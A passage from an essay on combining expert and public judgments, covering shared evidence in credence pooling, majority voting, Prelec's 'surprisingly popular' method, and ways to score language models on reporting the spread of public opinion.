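Neither pool accounts for how much evidence the experts share. Suppose all ten experts started at 50 per cent and one study moved each of them to 60. If they all read the same study, the pooled credence should be 60 per cent. If each read a different, independent study, each study multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the ten together multiply them by about 58, and the pooled credence should be 98 per cent. The stated credences are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to find out what evidence they are based on.

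Shared evidence also affects majority votes. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works only if individuals are right more often than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. If 11 experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same source, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. If each expert is right only 40 per cent of the time, independence lowers the majority's accuracy to 25 per cent.

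Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a large effect of this kind when they asked art professionals to estimate the prices of artworks. Professionals know that most works sell for less than $30,000, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognise one. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every person who held it.

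Researchers can test pooled forecasts against outcomes before using them as a standard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median dates for AI to reach the threshold on eight-hour software tasks were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for AI experts and 2037 for the public. Absolute error in years is a suitable score for these forecasts, because forecasters minimise their expected error by stating their true median. Superforecasters would be closest if a system reached the threshold by 2028, experts if it did so from 2030 to 2033, and the public if it took until 2034 or later. Superforecasters and experts would tie if it happened in 2029.

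One such result would not show which group to trust in general. Forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together, because faster progress than expected would favour early dates on every question. A good record on software tasks would also be weak evidence that the same people were right about AI's effect on friendships.

### The answer that is more popular than people expect

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to detect a mistaken majority without an answer key or an outcome. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

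Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to figures from McCoy in the trade publication RetailWire, only about a third of a crowd of MIT students correctly said "no", but the predicted share was 23 per cent, so "no" was surprisingly popular.

To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90 per cent of people say "yes". In the other, it isn't the capital and 60 per cent say "yes". People know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict a "yes" vote between 60 and 90 per cent. If only 60 per cent vote "yes", the vote is lower than predicted, which indicates that the correct answer is "no" even though most people said "yes".

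Asking people how confident they are would not always be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this by constructing two questions on which ideally rational people would cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the correct answers are opposite. The other question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
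| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average credence in "yes" | 50% | 50% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The predictions differ because people start with different background knowledge. For the Philadelphia claim, they expect 95 per cent to vote "yes" if it is true and 67 per cent if it is false. For the Columbia claim, they expect 67 and 17 per cent. They would therefore expect the same 67 per cent vote for a false claim about Philadelphia as for a true one about Columbia.

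A distributional pluralism score does not distinguish between these two questions. A model that said "yes" 67 per cent of the time would match the public perfectly on both, but it would give the correct answer twice as often on Columbia as on Philadelphia. Linear and logarithmic pools of credences would not distinguish between the questions either, because each respondent's credence is the same for both.

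With real respondents, the method also made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. On the 290 questions for which the researchers recorded people's confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The reduction in errors relative to the majority vote was much larger for state capitals (48 per cent) than for general knowledge (14 per cent).

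On 81 per cent of the general knowledge questions, the average predicted split was between 40 and 60 per cent, which left the method little room to overturn the majority. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT News for *Better wisdom from crowds* that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50/50, the surprisingly popular answer to a yes-or-no question is the majority answer.

The method can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has. If the available evidence is misleading, it will pick the answer that best fits that evidence. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this explicit by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

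On contested subjects, someone who wants an answer to win can predict a dishonestly low vote for it, which makes its real vote look surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions to discourage this. Honest mistakes about other people's views could have the same effect. If 10 per cent of the public believe in a conspiracy but people on average predict only 6 per cent, the conspiracy is the surprisingly popular answer. The theory rules this out by assuming that people know how others would vote if each answer were true, which is doubtful when people who disagree rarely talk to each other.

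Asking for predictions becomes impractical when there are many possible answers. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks respondents only for partial votes and predictions, and uses a new method to combine them. Researchers also can't apply this approach to existing surveys that never asked for predictions. Even when it works, it selects an answer without giving a probability, so it can't be used to determine how much doubt a model should express.

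### Reporting who believes what

A model can also give every user the same answer, which sets out the evidence and states what share of people hold each view. Researchers can then score those shares against surveys, without requiring the model to express each view as often as people hold it.

Scoring the figures a reply reports for each group removes the conflict between reference populations. No single answer distribution can match both scientists and the public on GM food, but one reply can state that 88 per cent of the scientists and 37 per cent of the public called it safe in Pew's 2014 surveys. Those figures are at a distance of zero from both groups, and the reply can still say what the evidence shows.

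The choice of metric matters here too, because a model's estimate of the true share is often uncertain. Suppose a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to 40 per cent of people holding a view, and a 40 per cent probability to 70 per cent holding it. Expected total variation is lowest if the model reports the median, 40 per cent, while expected squared error is lowest if it reports the mean, 52 per cent. Reporting both possibilities with their probabilities would be more informative than either figure.

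Tuned models already do part of this. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial questions, with five answers to each. GPT-4 classified every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the tuned model mostly presented both sides and was more consistent from one answer to the next. The tuned model would do worse on a distributional score for this. If everyone in the public says "yes" or "no" and a model always says "both", the total variation distance is 1.

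Lake and colleagues also used 50 open-ended questions to check whether tuning had removed useful information. What the tuned model left out of the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. They conclude that one long reply from the tuned model contains much of what the base model spreads over several. The study used Llama 2, an old model, and another model did the grading, so these results may not apply to current systems.

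An answer that presents both sides may not report how many people hold each view or what the evidence shows. One of the 434 questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. An answer that treated "yes" and "no" as equally credible would count as "both", but it would clearly be false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to train systems to cover more viewpoints, but such systems would still need a separate test of accuracy. Little research has examined such answers so far. Only four of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani could classify concern Overton pluralism, and none of those four tests it by country or subgroup.

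A fair test would give separate marks for the factual claim, the reported share of people holding each view, and the range of views covered. A single combined score would let accurate poll figures make up for a false factual claim. The mark for reported shares would need to allow for sampling error in the survey, which may be years old by the time a user asks. Models' stated percentages were often far off in tests by Meister and colleagues, so current figures from a search may be more reliable than a model's memory.

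Accurate figures can still mislead if a reply reports only one group. A reader who sees only the public's figure could think that most scientists also had doubts about GM food.
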